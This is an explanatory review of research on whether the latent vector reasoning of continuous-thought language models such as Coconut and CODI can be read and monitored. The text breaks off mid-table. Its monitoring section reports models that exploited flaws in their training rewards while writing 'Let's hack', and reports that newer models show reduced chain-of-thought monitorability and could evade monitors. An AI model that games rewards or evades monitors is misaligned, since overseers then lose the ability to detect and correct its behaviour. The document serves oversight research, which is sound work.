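# Whether humans can read the latent reasoning of continuous-thought models, and what attention shows about where it happens

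## What continuous-thought models are and what it means to read them

A continuous-thought model is a language model that does its intermediate reasoning in vectors (long lists of numbers) and feeds them back into itself without first turning them into words. An ordinary reasoning model writes its intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought, which anyone can read. Between the question and the answer, a continuous-thought model instead produces a handful of vectors, called latent thoughts, that nobody designed to be readable.

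Much of the work on reading these vectors concerns two models, Coconut and CODI. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, at Meta. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from King's College London, introduced a different way of training the same kind of loop. These models are attractive partly because they can be faster. Hao and colleagues argue that most words in a written solution only keep the prose fluent, and on grade-school arithmetic their model took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for the version that writes its steps.

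### From words to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a short number is usually one token. The model looks up a vector for each input token and passes it up through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call any vector inside the model a hidden vector or hidden state. Near the top of the stack, the hidden vector reflects less of the input token and more of what the model has computed by that point in the text.

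Information moves between positions in the text only through attention heads, and each layer has several. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the ones before it, then gathers information from each in proportion to its weight. A head that puts 0.7 of its weight on the token "12" gathers mostly what the residual stream holds at that token in that layer. Because a head can't put weight on later positions, information can move from the question to the answer but not back.

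The output layer converts the top vector at the last position, *h*, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probabilities are softmax(*Wh*), where *W* is a learned matrix with one row per token and softmax turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

Within one position, then, information only moves up. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, the architecture just described, a result computed in the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

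### The latent loop

Continuous-thought models open a second route from the top of the stack to the bottom. After the question comes a special marker that begins latent reasoning. The model runs through its layers as usual, but it skips the output layer, and the top vector itself becomes the next input. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write Coconut and CODI as one loop. With the indices shifted so that counting starts at 1, it is

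$$h_t = F\big(x,\; g(h_1),\, \dots,\, g(h_{t-1})\big), \qquad \text{next input} = g(h_t).$$

Here *x* is the prompt, up to and including the begin-thought marker. *F* is one pass through all the layers, with the result taken at the last position, and *h*ₜ is latent thought *t*. The function *g* prepares the thought for its return to the bottom layer. In Coconut *g* is the identity, so the vector goes back unchanged. In CODI *g* is a small trained two-layer network followed by a normalisation step. Without *g*, CODI's accuracy on arithmetic drops only slightly, from 43.7% to 42.5%.

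A run usually has six thoughts. The model first reads the question and the begin-thought marker, and the top vector at the marker is thought 1. This thought passes through *g* into the first latent position. The model then computes through all its layers again, attending back to the question and the marker, and the new top vector is thought 2. This repeats until thought 6 has gone in. The program that runs the model then inserts an end-thought marker, and the model returns to producing words to give its answer. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decided when to stop, but it worked about as well as a fixed count, so they kept the fixed count.

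Thought 1 is the vector the model produces at the begin-thought marker. At latent position *t*, the model takes in thought *t* and produces thought *t* + 1 at its top layer. The sixth latent position therefore produces a seventh vector, which the model never takes as input because the end-thought marker comes next. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, count from zero, so their "Latent 0" is thought 1 and their "Latent 6" is the seventh vector.

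A latent position also contains more than the thought that entered it. When the model produces its answer, each attention head takes information from the latent positions at its own layer. A number might be absent from thought 3 when it enters the model, appear at the third latent position halfway through the layers, and still reach the answer. Locating the reasoning therefore requires looking at layers as well as positions.

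The loop skips the output layer, but a researcher can still apply that layer to a latent thought and list the highest-scoring tokens. This method, called vocabulary projection or the logit lens, is the standard first tool for reading latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues mention that researchers can still use it for probing, although they do not intend the thoughts to map back to language.

### Three test tasks

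Nearly all the evidence comes from a few datasets that differ in important ways. GSM8k-Aug consists of grade-school word problems. Its makers used GPT-4 to expand an older training set to about 385,000 examples and reduced the solutions to bare equations. In one problem, the goal is to find how much John pays to have his grass cut in a year. He cuts it to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches, and each cut costs $100. The reference solution, or gold trace, is 4 − 2 = 2, then 2 / 0.5 = 4, then 12 / 4 = 3, then 100 × 3 = 300. The partial results 2, 4 and 3 are its intermediate values. Dilgren and Wiegreffe count between one and eight steps per gold trace.

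PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories, which the model solves by following "is-a" links. For example, the last few links of a PrOntoQA problem might say that Stella is a yumpus, each yumpus is a lorpus, and every lorpus is floral. The model must then decide whether "Stella is not floral" is true or false (it is false). The full problems need six steps and mix them with irrelevant statements. ProsQA asks which of two categories something belongs to. For example, if Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, is Tom a lempus or a scrompus? These links are part of a graph with 23 nodes and 36 links on average, many of which don't help the model reach the answer. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require planning, and they interpret Coconut's success on it as a search along several branches at once, but later studies dispute this interpretation.

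Guessing gets about half the answers right on either logic puzzle but almost none on the arithmetic, so accuracies are not comparable across tasks. The arithmetic also suits vocabulary projection unusually well, because its intermediate values are mostly small whole numbers, which have tokens in the vocabulary.

### Learning from readable solutions

Hao and colleagues first train Coconut to write out the whole solution, then replace the written steps with latent thoughts in stages, starting from the first step. In arithmetic problems, two thoughts replace each step. For the grass problem, the model in the first of these stages produces two thoughts in place of 4 − 2 = 2 and still writes the other three equations. In the next stage, four thoughts replace the first two equations, and in the one after that, six replace the first three. A last stage keeps the six thoughts and drops any remaining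 written steps, so the model goes straight from six vectors to the answer, 300. For the logic puzzles, they use one thought per step and six stages.

At every stage, the training signal comes only from the text after the thoughts, so there is no target for what a thought should contain. Hao and colleagues stress that their objective trains a thought to help predict what comes afterwards, not to compress the step it replaces. Coconut therefore doesn't have to hold the number 2 anywhere in thoughts 1 and 2, though it is natural to guess that it does.

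CODI does without stages. A single model practises two modes side by side. In the written mode it learns to write the steps and the answer. In the latent mode it receives only the question, produces six thoughts and then gives the answer. A third term in the training objective links the two. Both modes arrive at the phrase "The answer is:", and training pulls the latent mode's hidden vectors at the colon toward those of the written mode, in every one of the model's *M* layers:

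$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^{\,l}_{\text{written}}] - h^{\,l}_{\text{latent}}\,\big|.$$

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which treats the written mode's vector as a fixed target, so the correction works only through the latent mode. In the written mode, the colon can attend to all the steps before it, and its hidden vectors reflect what those steps contributed. The latent mode must reach a similar state with six thoughts and no text.

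When training CODI, Shen and colleagues delete the last equation from every written solution. Otherwise, the written mode could copy the answer from that equation, and the vectors at the colon would hold little reasoning worth matching. Accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7% when they left the equation in. On the grass problem, CODI would train on the steps that give 2, 4 and 3 but never on 100 × 3 = 300, so finding no 300 in its thoughts doesn't mean the reading has failed.

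Both methods depend heavily on solutions that people can read, so every later finding about legibility depends on them too. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut directly in its final form, with no written steps, it scored 14.4% on arithmetic, compared with 34.1% for the staged version and 16.5% for a model trained to answer immediately. On PrOntoQA, the unstaged version scored 52.4%, roughly what guessing would give. CODI without the alignment term fell to 24.5%.

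In another variant, Shen and colleagues took the target vectors from a separate, fixed model and did not train the latent model to write solutions itself. Accuracy dropped to 27.1%, and the thoughts no longer decoded into anything meaningful. When the latent model also learned to write solutions, accuracy recovered to 42.2%. So the readable content that researchers find in CODI may depend a good deal on the same weights also producing text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe similarly warn that the legibility in their own results may be an artefact of training on gold traces, and that vocabulary projection may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning during pretraining. This possible dependence on training is probably the largest caveat on the whole literature.

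Most experiments use small models, either GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, or a version of Llama with about a billion. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends both methods to a model with four billion. Hao and colleagues tried Coconut on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, with one thought per step, but its advantage over answering immediately shrank to 1.4 percentage points (43.6% against 42.2%).

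### Why people who monitor AI systems care

Developers already use written chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour, typically with an automated monitor that reads the chain and flags anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training rewards. They argue that such monitoring can work because models need the text as working memory on hard tasks and tend to think aloud even on easier ones. Latent reasoning could undermine the first reason, since a model that can return its results to the bottom layer as vectors may not have to write any of them down.

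Written chains of thought are an imperfect record of a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the chains omit parts of the reasoning, and that a model could do the objectionable part internally while the text looks benign. Monitors that read the chains have still caught misbehaviour. A fair test of latent thoughts would therefore compare them with this imperfect but useful record rather than with a perfect transcript.

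Safety researchers use "neuralese" to mean machine reasoning in a form that people cannot reliably understand. In September 2026, concern about it extended to a commercial system when *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in its Astra model (Hashim, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he did not deny the recurrence. According to Fortune (2026), he and several colleagues accused *The Information* of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited the recurrence.

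Recurrent depth is a smaller change to an ordinary language model than Coconut or CODI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the toy example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times, which amounts to eight layers of processing, and then writes a token as usual. Coconut and CODI feed the output of the last layer back into the first and write nothing between the question and the answer. Findings about Coconut and CODI do not automatically apply to Astra, and the reports about Astra do not show that OpenAI has deployed a continuous-thought model.

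OpenAI's measurements are less reassuring than its reply to the press. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a substantial decrease in the monitorability of the model's written chains. OpenAI also concedes in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Those findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, but so does better pretraining, so it is hard to blame Astra's decline on looping alone. They expect models to become harder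 to monitor through their chains as they grow more capable.

### Four senses of "legible"

Researchers who call latent thoughts interpretable and those who deny it often have different tests in mind. The easiest test to pass is translation with the solution already known. The researcher takes the gold trace and looks for its intermediate values in the vocabulary projections. In the grass problem, this means checking whether "4" appears among the top tokens of one thought and "3" among those of a later one. The test takes little compute, even on thousands of problems, but a model can pass it by chance, since ten tokens from each of six thoughts give a small number sixty chances to appear. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also measure how often solutions to unrelated problems turn up by accident.

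An overseer rarely has the solution, so to translate the thoughts they must decide which of those sixty tokens matter and how they fit together, then find a way to check the result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose candidate steps and test them by editing the question. If a thought encodes 2 / 0.5 = 4, changing the growth rate to one inch a month should turn its 4 into a 2.

That check changes the question and observes the thought, so it doesn't establish whether the thought affects the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the traces they recover play a causal role. To show that the content of a thought causes the answer, a researcher has to change the thought itself and test whether the answer changes to match the new content. Aswal and colleagues argue that neither decodable values nor attention patterns can substitute for such experiments. They also ask for a matched control, a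 model that lacks the latent loop or its special training but is otherwise as similar as possible, because a pattern that also appears in the control cannot be caused by the loop.

A latent thought can translate into a correct intermediate result without affecting the model's answer. In an invented example, Mia buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives 2 pens away, and the model must work out how many are left. The solution is 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 2 = 10. A researcher projects thought 2 onto the vocabulary and finds "12" ranked first, and finds the corresponding product in hundreds of similar problems. But suppose the model had already worked out 12 while processing the question, and the attention heads that produce the answer read it from the question positions and give the latent positions no weight. The 12 in thought 2 is then a copy that the answer doesn't use. If the researcher replaces thought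 2 with the one from a problem about 5 boxes of 4 pens, where the product is 20, the model still answers 10. It would have answered 18 if the answer depended on the thought.

Safety researchers need the remaining sense of reading, in which an overseer can rely on what is read. Even for written chains, clear text isn't enough. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats both legibility and coverage, roughly how much of the necessary reasoning the chain contains, as aspects of monitorability. A reading of latent thoughts would have to hold up in three cases that word problems about grass and pens barely test: when the model is wrong, when the questions are unlike those it trained on, and when the reasoning includes something that the model's training discourages it from showing.

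A thought can also be readable in one of the four senses without being readable in the one before it. Researchers could show by intervention that a thought drives the answer without knowing how to put its content into words. A thought with no effect on the answer, like Mia's spare 12, might still help a monitor reliably detect what the model has computed elsewhere.

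## Whether the model needs its latent thoughts

If a continuous-thought model gives the same answer after a researcher deletes its latent thoughts, a translation of those thoughts may not explain the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore recommend checking that a task requires latent thoughts before analysing how the model uses them.

To test whether a model needs its latent thoughts, researchers can delete the thoughts from a trained model, train one model to answer both with and without thoughts and compare the two modes, or alter the thoughts. These tests can give conflicting results even for the same kind of model on the same task. On grade-school arithmetic, Coconut loses most of its accuracy when researchers delete its thoughts, yet a version also trained to answer directly does about as well without thoughts as with them.

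### Stopping the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe took models trained to produce six thoughts and made them answer early by inserting the end-thought marker after zero to five thoughts. They compared each early answer with the one the same model gave after all six, and recorded two numbers. The first match is the smallest number of thoughts at which the early answer agrees with the six-thought answer. The stable match is the smallest number after which the answer stops changing.

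Suppose a model answers 50 with no thoughts, 48 with one, 70 with two, 90 with three, and 70 with four, five or six. Its first match is 2, where it first gives its final answer of 70, and its stable match is 4, after which the answer no longer changes. The stable match is stricter, since a model can give its final answer early and then switch to another. Both measures compare each answer with the model's final one, so they show when the model settles on an answer, whether or not it is correct.

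The test covered Coconut and CODI, each built on both GPT-2 Small and the one-billion-parameter Llama, with a separate model for each task. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the latent models rarely needed any thoughts to reach a stable answer. On the same two tasks, models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it when the test removed it one whole step at a time. On GSM8k-Aug, every model needed at least some of its reasoning, but the latent models needed a smaller share than the models that wrote theirs out.

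The logic result is awkward because latent reasoning looks strongest on ProsQA. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, the GPT-2 Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 74.2% for a model that wrote out its steps and 76.0% for one that answered immediately. Hao and colleagues attributed that kind of advantage to a search through several branches during the latent thoughts. A model that gives the same answers without latent thoughts can't need them for its advantage. It might still search while it reads the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, or during its latent thoughts when it has them.

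### Removing the thoughts from models with and without a loop

Aswal and colleagues ran a similar removal test on a wider set of models, including two controls. Besides Coconut and CODI, they trained a "curriculum-perturbed" Coconut. It has the same latent loop, but each stage of its training draws examples from other stages with probability 0.3, so the training doesn't move cleanly from written steps to latent ones.

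The other control, pause-as-thought, follows Coconut's format and staged training but has no loop, so the model never feeds an output back as an input. The latent positions instead hold learned tokens that are the same for every problem. The model can still use those positions to process the question, since each one attends to the text before it. Any difference between Coconut and pause-as-thought should therefore come mainly from the loop.

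Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts by skipping the loop entirely in the first three models and dropping the learned tokens in pause-as-thought. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the thoughts and then without them.

| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
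| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.8 → 3.9 |

The ProsQA results match those of the early-stopping test. Only the GPT-2 version of perturbed Coconut lost more than a fraction of a point. Pause-as-thought, which has no loop, scored 95.4% on ProsQA, while a GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps scored 79.0%. So most of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA probably comes from the staged training.

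On arithmetic, the GPT-2 Coconut lost more than three-quarters of its correct answers and CODI lost about two-fifths. The Llama version of pause-as-thought, which has no looped vectors, fell just as steeply, from 26.8% to 3.9%, so a large drop doesn't show that looped vectors contain the reasoning. It can mean that the model did useful work at the extra positions, or that it had never learned to answer without them.

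Coconut's score after removal supports the same conclusion. Without its thoughts, the GPT-2 Coconut model got 7.7% of the arithmetic problems right. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 to answer the same kind of problem immediately, and it got 16.8%. If removal only took away the benefit of the thoughts, Coconut should have scored about 16.8% too, but it scored less than half that.

Perturbed Coconut did better on arithmetic without its latent thoughts, at least in the GPT-2 version. This may be because its training mixes in stages where the model writes out its steps, so it goes back to writing them when it has no latent thoughts. Its accuracy without them, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% of the model that always writes out its steps, but accuracy alone can't confirm this explanation.

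### Comparing two modes of one model

A fairer test of what the thoughts contribute uses a latent model that has also learned to answer without them. The usual comparison is with a separate model trained only to give answers. But the latent model was also trained on worked solutions, which the answer-only model was not, and some of the latent models made more passes over the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thoughts.

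Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained twelve models, covering the three tasks, two base models and two latent methods. Each model could answer in three modes: directly, after latent thoughts, or after written steps. Each model's three modes share the same weights and training data, so a difference in accuracy between them comes from what the model does when it answers.

On the logic puzzles, the advantage of latent thoughts over direct answers nearly disappeared. Coconut scored the same with either, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 models scored higher with latent thoughts than with written steps, by 6.0 points for Coconut and 7.4 for CODI. But direct answers beat written steps by about as much, so the written steps seem to have lowered scores more than the latent thoughts raised them.

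Arithmetic is the more surprising case because removal did so much damage there. Coconut's latent mode scored 0.3 points below its direct mode on GPT-2 and 0.9 points above it on Llama. CODI's latent mode scored 5.9 points above its direct mode on GPT-2 and 2.4 points below it on Llama. Written steps helped more than latent thoughts in all four arithmetic models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

The three-mode design comes from an earlier experiment in which latent thoughts did help a CODI model, also built on the one-billion-parameter Llama. It scored 36.72% on GSM8k when it answered directly, 41.60% with latent thoughts and 42.10% with written steps. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, latent thoughts raised its accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3%. On commonsense questions they made no real difference (67.2% without them, 66.9% with them). The two Llama versions of CODI were trained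 on different mixtures of data, and latent thoughts helped only one of them on GSM8k. Latent thoughts can probably improve arithmetic somewhat in a model that can also answer directly, but the size of the gain depends on the training.

Coconut can collapse without its thoughts, even though a direct-answer mode trained on the same data does just as well, if it has learned to do part of the computation in those thoughts. In the problem about Mia's pens, suppose an ordinary Coconut computes 3 × 4 = 12 at its second latent position. In its final stage of training, it always had that position before an immediate answer, so it was never trained to compute the 12 by the end of the question. When a researcher deletes the thoughts, the model has to answer before it has computed the product.

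A three-mode model's training also includes examples where the answer immediately follows the question. These examples train the same weights to compute 12 at the question positions, and the model can end up about as accurate that way. An ordinary Coconut may therefore depend on its latent positions for computation it could have learned to do at the question positions.

The three-mode comparison has its own weakness. Once direct practice has taught a model to find the 12 while reading, less is left to compute at its latent positions, even in latent mode. A small gap between the modes therefore shows that training can replace the latent thoughts, but not that an ordinary Coconut model, which never had that practice, doesn't use them.

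### Swapping and altering the thoughts

Deleting a thought also changes the length and format of the input, which may cause errors unrelated to the model's reasoning. Altering the thoughts without removing them partly avoids this problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, much larger than most models in this literature. They trained each model on PrOntoQA with Coconut's staged method, using five latent thoughts.

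They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and randomly swapped the latent thoughts between questions. A chemistry question might receive the thoughts the model had produced for a law question. If the answers depended on the content of the thoughts, accuracy should have fallen.

Swapping the latent thoughts hardly lowered accuracy. The Llama 3 model went from 60.9% to 61.0%, Qwen 2.5 from 71.3% to 69.9%, and Falcon 3, the most affected, from 74.4% to 71.0%. When Zhang and colleagues swapped written chains of thought in the same way, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points. Swapping written chains changed 53% to 75% of answers, while swapping latent thoughts changed 8% to 23%.

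In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to change a model's persona by editing its reasoning. They trained a probe to detect a personality trait in the model's hidden vectors, then changed each vector just enough to change the probe's classification. GPT-4o judged whether the resulting answers showed the intended persona. Editing Qwen's written chain of thought raised the share of answers that did from 8% to 93.75%, but editing its latent thoughts raised it only from 7.5% to 9.5%. Editing the latent thoughts changed this share by no more than about four percentage points in any of the four models.

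The evidence from Zhang and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that Coconut's latent thoughts are placeholders that encode little reasoning. The models had never learned to use latent thoughts for the exam and opinion questions they were tested on. They learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, where the smaller models barely need their thoughts either. The comparison with written chains is also uneven, because a written chain usually ends by stating or implying an answer, so a chain from another question can give the model a wrong option to copy. Swapping latent thoughts also changed the answer in nearly a quarter of Falcon's cases, though it had little effect on overall accuracy.

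They also tested whether Coconut training encourages shortcuts, meaning superficial cues that happen to predict the right answer. In one experiment, they rearranged the MMLU training questions so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C, and left the test questions balanced. About 70% of the resulting Llama 3 model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

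The effect was far larger on HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions that require combining several facts. For each training question, GPT-4o wrote a passage full of information about the correct answer without identifying it as the answer. A model trained with these passages scored close to 100% when a test question came with such a passage, 13% when it came with none, and nearly 0% when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without them scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

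Zhang and colleagues partly blame the latent thoughts because of the timing. After the first round of training, when the model still wrote all its steps, the planted cue accounted for about 20% of its answers on the misleading questions. From the second round, when latent thoughts began to replace steps, that figure was close to 100%. But by then the model had also seen the planted passages for longer. Separating the two causes would require a model that trained on the same biased data for just as long but kept writing its steps, which the main experiments don't include. They show that a Coconut model can learn a shortcut very thoroughly, but whether latent thoughts make that more likely remains open.

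### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

A model might ignore its latent thoughts because it has only learned to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning might lead it to use those thoughts, since it rewards good results however the model reaches them. Kshirsagar (2026) tested this in *The Weight of Silence* by running the same set of interventions on a chess model before and after reinforcement learning.

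The model started as Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. It was trained on 12,002 chess positions, each with a good move and a written explanation in five sections. Kshirsagar then replaced the sections with latent thoughts, two per section. The model chose a legal move in 48% of test positions with four thoughts but only 19% with six, so Kshirsagar went back to the four-thought version. Reinforcement learning then penalised illegal moves and false claims of checkmate, and rewarded legal moves according to how close they came to the best one. The share of legal moves rose to 61%, or 58% in the separate run used as the baseline for the interventions.

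The table shows the percentage of legal moves under each intervention. The first two columns of results use the same 100 positions. The last column repeats the test on 1,000 positions, but only for the model after reinforcement learning.

| What filled the four latent positions | Before | After | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
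| Random vectors of normal length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Vectors of zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

Replacing the thoughts with an average vector, or with noise, made no statistically detectable difference. Removing them lowered the score by 2 points in the larger test, a small but significant drop. The original thoughts carried little information about the board, because the latent training had produced nearly the same four vectors for every position. Kshirsagar measured how closely thoughts from different boards pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical, and found an average of 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning.

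Filling the latent positions with zeros lowers the model's score by 45 points, while removing them altogether lowers it by only 2, even though removal deletes at least as much information. Vectors of zeros did not appear in the model's training, and they seem to break its ability to produce a move at all. In the larger test, only 19% of its outputs under zeros were in the right format. An experimenter who had tried only zeros might have wrongly concluded that the thoughts were essential.

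Kshirsagar argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disturbed thoughts without making it rely on them. The claim about reliance is well supported for this model, but the claim about robustness depends on whether one compares the proportion of legal moves kept or the number lost. When the thoughts were replaced with zeros, the model kept 1 of its 48 legal moves before reinforcement learning and 9 of 58 after it, a significant difference in proportion. It lost 47 legal moves before and 49 after, and Kshirsagar reports no significant gain by that measure.

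There was also little reason to expect reinforcement learning to improve the thoughts, because its training signal reached only the words that followed them. Kshirsagar tried a variant in which the model chose a token at each latent position and fed that token's vector back in, so that the signal could pass through those positions. After the same number of training steps, this variant reached only 50% legality. But the method for passing the signal through is known to be biased, so the variant may have failed because it was hard to train.

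These chess results all come from a single training run on a model that never played well, matching the chess engine's preferred move only 9% or 10% of the time. Latent thoughts seem to have mattered more in Switch, a latent-reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. According to Kshirsagar, Switch's developers found that replacing its thoughts with random vectors of normal length lowered its score by 9.5 points, and skipping the latent step lowered it by 19. However, they measured this only on problems the model had already solved with its latent step.

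### Why a dispensable thought may still be in use

Removing a latent thought tests whether it is dispensable, meaning that the model can reach the same answer without it. Researchers often report the result as though it also showed whether the thought was unused, meaning that it had no effect on the answer when it was present, but removal doesn't test this.

Aswal and colleagues point out that language models often have several internal routes to the same result, and one can take over when another fails. For example, a model might compute Mia's 12 both while reading the question and at a latent position, and the attention heads that produce the answer might combine the two copies. If the latent copy were deleted, the model would still have the other and would still answer 10. The latent copy would then be dispensable, even though it contributed to the answer whenever it was present. The same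 could be true of a three-mode model whose latent and direct modes score equally well.

To look for influence that removal would miss, Aswal and colleagues amplified part of each thought and watched for changed answers. They first found the directions in which a small change to the thought would most affect the model's error on the correct answer. If the columns of a matrix *B* are those directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, then *BB*ᵀ*h* is the part of thought *h* that lies along them. They replaced each thought with

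$$h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^{\top}h.$$

An α of 0 deletes that part of the thought, an α of 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and values above 1 amplify the part. As a control, the researchers scaled an equal number of random directions in the same way.

On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions lowered accuracy in every model, while deleting random ones did almost nothing. This fits the removal results and shows that the influence lies in a limited part of each vector. On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive directions preserved accuracy, but amplifying them could change the answer. For the Llama version of Coconut, doubling them changed no answers, multiplying them by 5 changed 50%, and multiplying them by 100 changed 79%. Amplifying random directions never changed more than 0.3%. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use latent thoughts to varying degrees, and that even dispensable ones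 can have some influence.

The ProsQA result is weaker evidence than it may appear that the model ordinarily uses its thoughts. The model never produces a thought like one with a component multiplied by 5, and Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range. The experiment shows that the rest of the model can respond to those directions, but it didn't respond at twice their normal strength. The Llama version of CODI never changed its ProsQA answers, even when the component was multiplied by 100. Restoring the original thoughts in a run with a different question also did not bring back the original ProsQA answer. The model may still have backup routes on ProsQA, but there is little sign so far that thoughts at their normal strength contribute to its answers.

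## Translating latent thoughts into numbers and words

Attempts to translate latent thoughts have focused on arithmetic, where the thoughts hold information about the particular problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe confirmed this by replacing each thought with the average thought for its position. On GSM8k-Aug, this lowered Coconut's accuracy by 26.0 percentage points on GPT-2 and 5.8 on Llama, and CODI's by 31.5 and 25.0. On the logic puzzles in PrOntoQA and ProsQA, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so they left those datasets out of their decoding experiments.

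### How vocabulary projection works

Vocabulary projection takes thought *h*ₜ, after the model's final normalisation step, and scores every token *v* in the vocabulary against it:

$$\text{score}(v) = w_v \cdot h_t = |w_v|\,|h_t|\cos\theta_v.$$

Here *w*ᵥ is token *v*'s row in the output matrix *W*, and θᵥ is the angle between that row and the thought. A token tends to rank near the top if its row points in roughly the same direction as the thought.

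The method assumes that whatever the thought represents lies close to the directions the output layer uses. Training enforces this for a vector that is about to become a word, because a bad fit produces the wrong word, but not for a latent thought, which never passes through the output layer. The assumption is still a reasonable guess for Coconut and CODI, since both also learn to write out solutions with the same weights. In CODI, however, researchers project *h*ₜ but the next position receives *g*(*h*ₜ), so a number they can read in the thought may have a different form by the time the model uses it.

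The ranked list also leaves out information. Each entry is a single token, so it can't show a number or an idea that takes several tokens. A thought can hold information in directions that slightly shift thousands of scores without lifting any token into the top ten. Dilgren and Wiegreffe use the top ten throughout. On the median problem, those ten tokens hold at least 90% of the probability for three of their four models, but CODI on Llama needs about 5,000 tokens to reach the same share.

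### Intermediate results in CODI's thoughts

Hao and colleagues illustrated the method on arithmetic with one thought from one problem. Shen and colleagues later applied it more widely to CODI. In one of their examples, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as many on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total through Wednesday. Finding Wednesday's distance takes three steps: 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28, and 41 − 28 = 13.

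Thought 1 projects to 24 and thought 3 to 28. The 28 appears again in thought 5 and in the seventh vector, while thoughts 2, 4 and 6 project to punctuation. CODI answers 13, which appears in none of the top-five lists. This is unsurprising because CODI's training leaves out the last equation of every solution. Shen and colleagues suggest that the thoughts between the results are placeholders or transitional states, perhaps because the model needs more than one pass to compute each result.

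Shen and colleagues then took the problems that CODI answered correctly and checked whether the intermediate results in the reference solution appeared among the top five tokens. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. However, they did not estimate how often a small number would match by chance among the roughly thirty tokens listed for each problem. They also left out the problems CODI got wrong, where an overseer would most want to read its reasoning.

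To test whether the decoded numbers account for CODI's performance, Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results before its answer, in the style of what they had decoded from CODI. It scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. They conclude that CODI learns something richer than the decoded results. The gap could also come from the different training methods, but it is still a reason not to treat the decoded list as a complete transcript.

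### Searching for a known solution

Matching single numbers doesn't show that the numbers fit together as a solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole gold traces instead. In their main example, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the model has to find how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The GPT-2 version of Coconut answers correctly, and its thoughts decode as follows.

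| Vector | Top token | Relevant numbers further down |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | symbol that precedes an answer | 3, 10 and, in tenth place, 30 |
| Thought 2 | 30 | |
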